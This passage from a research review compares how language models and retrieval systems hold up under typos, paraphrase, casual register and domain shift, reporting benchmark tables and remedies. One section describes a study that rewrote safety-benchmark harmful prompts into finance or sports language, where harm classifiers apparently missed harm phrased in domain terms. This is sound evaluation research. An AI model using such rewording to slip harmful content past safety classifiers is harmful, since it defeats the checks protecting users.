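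Adding more paraphrases of the same rule helps less than the larger number of answers suggests. With three paraphrases per rule, the benchmark has 1,500 answers but still only 500 rules, and a model that doesn't understand a rule will probably fail all three. If the three always succeed or fail together, treating them as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones when a test samples the same item repeatedly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides formulas for data that are paired and grouped in this way.

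*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also compares two samples from the same unchanged model, where a sound method should find no effect. A register benchmark should include the same test by running the original rules twice.

### How close do existing benchmarks come?

The following benchmarks each have some of these features.

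| | Otmakhova and colleagues (FLUKE) | Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* | Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate results for typos and register | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated runs of the unchanged input | None reported | Yes | None reported |
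| Matched severity | No | No | No |
| Check on the rewrites | People | Only some translations | Another model |
| Combinations of changes | No | No | No |

FLUKE comes closest to separating the changes. Averaging its published results over the five large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1) gives these rates of change in correctness, which count gains as well as losses:

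| Changed results (%) | Spelling errors | Casual style |
|---|---|---|
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 4.5 | 14.6 |
| Following instructions | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| Finding names in a text | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Finding contradictions in a dialogue | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Sentiment | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| School maths | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Average | 3.9 | 7.5 |

Casual style changed about twice as many results as spelling errors did. The paper's own averages, which include three small older models, are 2.9% for spelling and 11.3% for style. These averages overstate the gap because they appear to cover different tasks. The spelling average leaves out pronouns, names and instructions, while the style average leaves out sentiment and dialogue.

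Even a twofold gap is hard to interpret, because a casual rewrite changes much more of a sentence than a misspelling does. Some of the effect may also come from rewording alone. In the pronoun task, turning active sentences into passive ones changed 19.6% of the five models' results, more than casual style did. Subtracting the effect of a full paraphrase in the same register would solve this, but FLUKE doesn't include one. FLUKE also covers only casual English and Singlish, a variety spoken in Singapore, not official prose or specialist terms.

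One of FLUKE's more surprising findings, that reasoning models are less robust on some tasks, is doubtful because the team ran each test only once. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at a setting where answers vary by chance, while the other large models ran at the most predictable setting. On the name-finding task, at least 8% of DeepSeek R1's results changed under every kind of edit, even harmless ones. Nearly as many might have changed if the team had asked the same question twice. Each test also has only about 100 items. If 8 answers became wrong and 2 became right, the 6-point drop would have a standard error of 3.1 points.

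Bogavelli and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow included repeated runs. They tested 11 models on summarising support cases and chats, answering questions from documents, and filling in forms. Their score is 100 minus the percentage of outputs whose content changed and whose quality rose or fell.

| Score (0–100) | Same prompt twice | General edits | Parts of the prompt moved |
|---|---|---|---|
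| GPT-5.2 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 98.3 | 92.5 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8 | 76.2 | 63.3 |
| Average of 11 models | 94.3 | 85.5 | 76.3 |

Ministral 3 8B scored higher than GPT-5.2 under general edits, but it was also more consistent when the prompt was repeated unchanged. Relative to that baseline, Ministral 3 8B lost 5.8 points and GPT-5.2 lost only 2.6, so GPT-5.2 is more robust by this measure.

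However, the study can't compare noise with register, because "general edits" combines spelling, spacing, punctuation, capital letters, paraphrase and tone. Its data also come from a single field, computer support. GPT-4.1 wrote the test material, judged most of the answers, and was also one of the models tested, finishing second overall.

Changing the order of instructions and documents did twice as much harm on average as general edits, although the words stayed the same. In a register benchmark, if a staff order has its usual numbered paragraphs while the plain version is a single block, the effect of layout could be mistaken for an effect of register. Every version should therefore have the same text position, instructions and output format.

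Gugg and colleagues moved existing tests into new fields. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the prompts of four safety benchmarks for finance, social media, sports and chemical engineering. Claude 3 Haiku then rated how well the harmful prompts had kept their intent, and the average overall ratings ranged from 3.5 to 4.5 out of 5. The five models they tested are all old. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the change of field had large and inconsistent effects:

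| Harmful responses (%) | Original | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89.0 | 15.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 17.5 | 19.1 | 22.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.5 | 0.0 | 13.6 |

Mistral 7B looks far safer in finance, possibly because it refused more often, because the rewritten requests became less harmful, or because the classifier that labels responses missed harm expressed in financial language. Across the four benchmarks, Gugg and colleagues favour the last explanation. They point out that the benchmarks' classifiers rarely agreed with one another, although some disagreement is to be expected, since one detects refusals and another toxic language.

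To test the classifier by itself, researchers could rewrite a fixed set of harmful responses in financial language, have people confirm that the rewritten versions are equally harmful, and run the classifier on both versions. Any difference in its labels must then come from the classifier, because the model being tested is not involved.

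## Does protection against one kind of change help against the others?

Protection against one kind of change mostly doesn't help against the others, as far as researchers have measured. Models trained on noisy speech transcripts stopped losing accuracy on transcripts, but typing errors reduced their accuracy about as much as before. Some remedies raise scores on every kind of input, but often because they improve the system in general, including on clean text. The evidence is thin because most studies test a remedy only against the change it was designed for. No study seems to have tested one remedy against all four of noise, paraphrase, register shift and domain shift.

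### Is robustness one property?

If robustness were a single property, models that lose little accuracy to misspellings would also lose little to lay wording and scanning errors. The scores Kamble and colleagues published for 24 models on financial questions allow a rough check. A correlation of 1 between two accuracy drops would mean that one predicts the other exactly, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict the other.

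| Accuracy drops compared | All 24 models | Without one unusual model |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling and lay wording | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Misspelling and scanning errors | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Lay wording and scanning errors | 0.25 | 0.47 |

The unusual model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which did better on misspelt and lay questions than on the originals. The correlations are so imprecise that this one model can change their order. With 24 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.41 runs from about 0.01 to 0.70, and the interval for 0.25 includes zero. Many of the models are also closely related, so there are fewer than 24 independent cases.

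Chance probably makes the correlations too low, because noise in the misspelling drops limits how strongly they can correlate with anything else. The drops have a standard deviation of only 1.9 points across models. If misspelling switched 4% of a model's 220 answers between acceptable and unacceptable, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, enough to account for roughly half the observed variance. Rounding to whole points adds a little more noise.

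Kamble and colleagues also introduce an error in the other direction by subtracting every changed score from the same original score. A model that scored high on the originals by chance then appears to lose more to every change, which creates some correlation even between unrelated weaknesses. The true correlations could therefore be higher or lower than the ones in the table, and the data are consistent with either a moderate common factor or almost none.

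The differences can still matter to someone choosing a model. OpenAI's o1 lost 8 points to lay wording and 3 to scanning errors, while Qwen2.5 14B lost 1 to lay wording and 7 to scanning errors. A bank with clean files and inexperienced users might prefer Qwen2.5 14B, and a bank with old scans might prefer o1, though a few points of each difference may be chance.

Search models show a similar split between typos and rewording. Cao and colleagues found that typos lowered Contriever's recall 1.5 times as much as ModernBERT's, while round-trip translation lowered both by about a fifth. Altıntaş and colleagues likewise found in their tokeniser experiments that reading text as bytes reduced the harm from misspelling but not from colloquial wording.

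Earlier, larger-scale research on images reached a similar result. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 image classifiers. Robustness to artificial damage, such as blur or added noise, rarely carried over to natural shifts, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. The finding may not apply to text, but it is a reason not to assume that a language model made robust to simulated typos can handle a new kind of document.

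### Reward models that fail on rewording but not on new subjects

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test by comparing two types of reward model that differ in only one respect. Reward models score answers so that developers can train a language model or select from its output. The researchers trained both types from the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters), on the same pairs of better and worse answers.

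An explicit reward model computes the score from h, the language model's internal representation of the question x and answer y, using learned weights u:

r = u · h(x, y)

An implicit reward model uses the probability that the language model gives to the answer, compared with its probability before training:

r = β · ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π₀ and π are the probabilities before and after training, and β is a fixed constant. The second formula depends much more on the exact words. Suppose training makes "Yes" a more likely start to a good answer. Because the probabilities of all first words add up to 1, "Certainly" may become less likely, and an equally good answer that starts with it then gets a lower score. The explicit model avoids this problem if the two answers have similar internal representations.

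In a small controlled experiment, the better answers agreed with a statement and the worse ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit models both ranked all the original answers correctly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models still ranked 100% correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so training had pushed the paraphrases' scores in the wrong direction.

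The larger experiments added new subjects:

| Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on general chat** | | |
| New chat answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| **Trained on maths** | | |
| New maths answers | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths answers from another collection | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

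After training on chat, the implicit models did worse than the other type on reworded answers but about 10 points better on maths and code. After training on maths, they scored close to chance on a second collection of maths answers, which Razin and colleagues treat as a change of wording. After the same training, both types scored close to chance on chat and code. The type that is weaker on rewording was therefore no weaker on new subjects, and in one case was clearly stronger, though Razin and colleagues don't know why.

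The chat results are less clear when measured by the drop in accuracy. Rewording and translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by only 4.4, because the implicit models had less accuracy to lose. The controlled experiment and the maths results are therefore better evidence that implicit models are fragile to rewording. All of these results are for models that rank answers, and models that write answers may behave differently.

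### Training on altered examples

The most direct way to protect a model against one kind of change is to train it on that kind. *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of whether this protection carries over to other kinds. It mainly used RoBERTa-large, a small model from 2019, which had to decide whether a table supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained the model further on 500 statements altered in one way, then tested it on statements altered in other ways.

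| Change in accuracy (points) | Typos | Paraphrases | Changed numbers | Unaltered statements | Tables from new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on typos | +1.9 | +1.2 | −2.9 | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| Trained on paraphrases | +1.0 | −0.3 | +3.1 | +0.8 | −1.9 |
| Trained on changed numbers | −10.0 | −9.5 | +18.2 | −10.7 | −9.8 |
| Trained on all five kinds | −0.3 | −1.5 | +14.8 | −0.1 | −3.1 |

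Training on typos or paraphrases made little difference, even when the test used the same kind of change as the training data. Training on typos raised scores on paraphrases by 1.2 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance on 1,000 test statements.

Changed numbers are different because they often change the right answer. Training on them helped a lot with other changed numbers and with changed place names (up 12.8 points), but hurt everything else in the table, possibly because a wrong number usually makes a true statement false. A model that sees 500 such examples may simply learn to answer "contradicts" more often.

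The last row shows results for a mix of typos, paraphrases, and changes to numbers, places and negation, with 500 examples of each. Gupta and colleagues report an average gain of 8.5 points across the five kinds of change, while accuracy on unaltered statements hardly changed. The whole gain came from numbers, places and negation, the three kinds that can change the answer. The model did not improve on typos or paraphrases, and it lost about 3 points on tables from new domains.

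They also tried instructions instead of training. Compared with a prompt that had no examples, a prompt that explained typing errors and gave worked examples improved GPT-3.5 by 16.6 points on typos and 7.3 on paraphrases, while its accuracy on unaltered statements fell by one point. Compared with a prompt that gave worked examples of ordinary statements, the typo prompt gained only 4.6 points on typos and lost 0.4 on paraphrases. Most of the apparent transfer to paraphrases therefore came from showing the model how to reason through the task.

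In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test in Bangla with real noise. Their models picked out the word in a news sentence that signals an event and named the type of event. The team first trained them on newspaper sentences only, then on a mixture of newspaper sentences and automatic transcripts of television news. They tested both versions on clean newspaper text, on other transcripts, and on newspaper text with simulated typing errors in 10% to 40% of the words.

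| Points lost compared with clean text | Transcripts, newspaper training | Transcripts, mixed training | Typing errors, newspaper training | Typing errors, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT Large | 10.6 | −0.5 | 18.7 | 16.4 |
| XLM-R Large | 13.7 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| XLM-R Base | 11.9 | 2.1 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 | −1.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

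The scores are F1, which combines the share of events a model finds with the share of its findings that are right. For the first three models, all of the older BERT type, mixed training removed nearly all the loss on transcripts but almost none of the loss from typing errors. Sijan and colleagues conclude that mixed training makes these models much more robust, but they average the two losses, which obscures that the protection covers only transcripts.

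Training on one kind of noise evidently doesn't reliably help with another, so a bank that trains a model on scanned contracts can't assume it will cope better with customers' typing. The transcripts contain colloquial words and dialect forms as well as transcription errors, so the models may have adapted to spoken news in general rather than to the errors.

Mixed training did little or no harm to accuracy on clean text. The three older models changed by less than a point, while Gemma gained 5.0 points and Llama 7.4. Gemma and Llama improved by about as much on text with typing errors, so the gap between their accuracy on clean text and on text with errors stayed about the same. The mixed training set was nearly twice as large, and the extra examples may have helped more than the noise in them. Adding the same number of clean sentences instead would have tested this.

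### Cleaning the input first

Another approach repairs the text before the model uses it, without changing the model. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) asked models to correct damaged instructions for three classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. They tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. They used an automatic search to find the damage that lowered accuracy most, so the losses are larger than ordinary errors would cause.

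| Relative accuracy drop (%) | Character edits | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| The model corrects the instruction once | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| A model trained to correct instructions, run repeatedly | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Majority vote over several rewordings | 3.7 | 13.0 |
| Training to give damaged and clean instructions similar internal states | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| Replacing improbable words with likelier ones | 11.0 | 18.2 |

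A single correction removed about four fifths of the loss from character edits but only a quarter of the loss from replaced words. Unlike a misspelling, a replaced word may leave no visible error to correct even though it changes the task, as when someone changes "shall" to "should" in a regulation.

The specially trained corrector did better on word-level attacks, but its 2,900 training pairs came from collections of many kinds of attack, so this isn't transfer from one kind of damage to another. The test instructions also came from one of those collections, PromptBench, so the corrector may do worse on unfamiliar instructions.

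None of the methods made a noticeable difference to accuracy on clean instructions. Their main drawback is that they need at least one extra call to a model. A firm makes that call once for a fixed instruction, but would have to make it for every customer question.

Agrawal and colleagues left paraphrase for later work and didn't test specialist language, where the method could do harm. The last row of the table shows that accuracy falls further when a program treats unlikely words as damage. In a staff order, "materiel" and "RTB" are unlikely but correct. Anyone who wants to clean military or legal text automatically should first run the cleaner on undamaged documents and count how many terms it changes.

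### Changing the search

In RAG systems, much of the harm from rewording arises in the search, so two remedies target that step. Query expansion adds to or replaces the user's question before the search. Cao and colleagues tested a form called HyDE, in which a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question and the system searches for real passages similar to it. Reranking re-sorts the retrieved passages after the search.

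HyDE also comes closest to testing whether it helps to rewrite questions in the documents' register. It searches with an imaginary article instead of the question, and that article looks much more like a real encyclopedia article than a casual question does, even if its facts are wrong.

On PopQA, with the ModernBERT search program, HyDE raised recall by an average of only 2.6% for typos and the three changes of register. It lowered recall by 5.4% for the original questions and by 11% for questions that had gone through round-trip translation. It probably lowered recall for the translated questions because the imaginary passage repeats any name that translation has damaged and adds invented details, which leads the search further from the right passage.

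The answers followed the same pattern. With Qwen2.5 7B, answer match rose by 3.8% for the changed questions and fell by 1.9% for the originals. A team that reports only accuracy drops would count the narrower gap as an improvement in robustness, but about a third of the narrowing came from worse answers to the original questions.

Reranking helped with both the original and the changed questions, and it helped more with the changed ones. Its gains would cut the average relative drop for Qwen2.5 7B from about 20% to 15%. Its only drawback here is the time needed to read and sort the passages. Because the gain is an average over typos, translation and register, it is the best evidence of broad protection among these remedies. This makes sense because all these changes push good passages too far down the list, and reranking moves them back up. It can't help when the right passage is missing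 from the list, or when the collection contains only an outdated rule.

### Further training on a field's texts

Training on a field's documents should help with domain shift, and it might also make the model more familiar with the field's register and terms. Park and colleagues raised Qwen3 8B's score on defence questions by 14 points this way. They did not test the model with typos, paraphrases or plain-English versions of the same questions, so it is unknown whether the training made it more robust to any of these changes.

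They did measure the cost on general tests, which cover subjects such as school maths and science:

| Stage | Average on five general tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 64.0 |
| After training on doctrine | 63.0 |
| After question-and-answer training | 61.1 |
| After training on better and worse answers | 63.4 |

On the five tests included in the average at every stage, the final model scored half a point lower than the starting model. Its published average, 64.7%, is slightly higher than the starting model's because the averages for the last two stages also include a sixth test, of instruction following. On that test, the final model scored 5.4 points below the standard chat version of Qwen3 8B. These losses are modest, and Park and colleagues limited them by mixing general material into every stage.

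Training on doctrine itself may have contributed little. A version trained with only the other two stages scored 84.6% on the multiple-choice defence questions, compared with 86.0% for the full model, a difference of about 14 questions out of 973.

In finance, the results of specialised training are mixed. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, inserted errors into 973 Chinese financial documents and asked models to find and classify them. Two of the models, DianJin-R1 and Fin-R1, are finance versions of Qwen2.5 7B:

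| F1 (0–100) | All errors | Errors that need financial knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.9 | 8.3 |
| DianJin-R1 | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Fin-R1 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 17.4 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 40.0 | 38.6 |

DianJin-R1 did better than its base model, but Fin-R1 did worse than its own, so financial training by itself doesn't guarantee an improvement. DianJin-R1 was also trained to reason step by step. Because this kind of reasoning more than doubled Qwen3 8B's score, DianJin-R1's gain may come as much from reasoning as from financial training. A newer general model with reasoning did far better than either specialist.

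He and colleagues also trained Qwen3 14B to find errors, which raised its score on that task from 43.2 to 53.9. They then tested it on other financial tasks with unaltered inputs. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on exam questions and rose by 2.2 on text classification, while the score for extracting relations between companies and other entities fell by 2.0. So the training did little damage on these tasks but brought no general improvement in finance. The 10.7-point gain may also be partly specific to the benchmark, because the same automatic procedure produced the errors for training and testing.

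### Would a glossary help?

A glossary is the easiest remedy for unfamiliar terms. The system looks up the specialized terms in a question or document and adds their definitions to the prompt. It can also map lay words to official ones before a search. No published test seems to measure how much a glossary reduces the performance loss from a terminology shift, or whether it does harm when the terms are already familiar.

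The Bangla experiments come closest to testing this. Sijan and colleagues trained each generative model once with definitions of the event types in its prompts and once with only their names. For Gemma 3 4B, definitions raised the score by 5.4 points on clean text and by 3.1 on text with typing errors, so the loss from typing errors grew. For Llama 3.1 8B, they raised the score by 2.3 points on clean text and by 8.3 on transcripts, so the loss on transcripts shrank. Definitions helped both models in every condition, but only sometimes made them more robust. The definitions explained the labels the models had to assign, not difficult words in the text.

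A glossary for orders or regulations would need separate entries for different documents, since "fix" means one thing in targeting and another in Army tactics. It would not help with long official sentences, and a careless entry could introduce an error, for example by treating "security incident" and "notification incident" as synonyms.

The team could test a glossary with little extra work by running all the benchmark's successive versions of the same rule with and without the definitions. A glossary that works should recover most of the accuracy lost to military terms, have little effect on the loss from staff register, and leave the score on the plain original unchanged.
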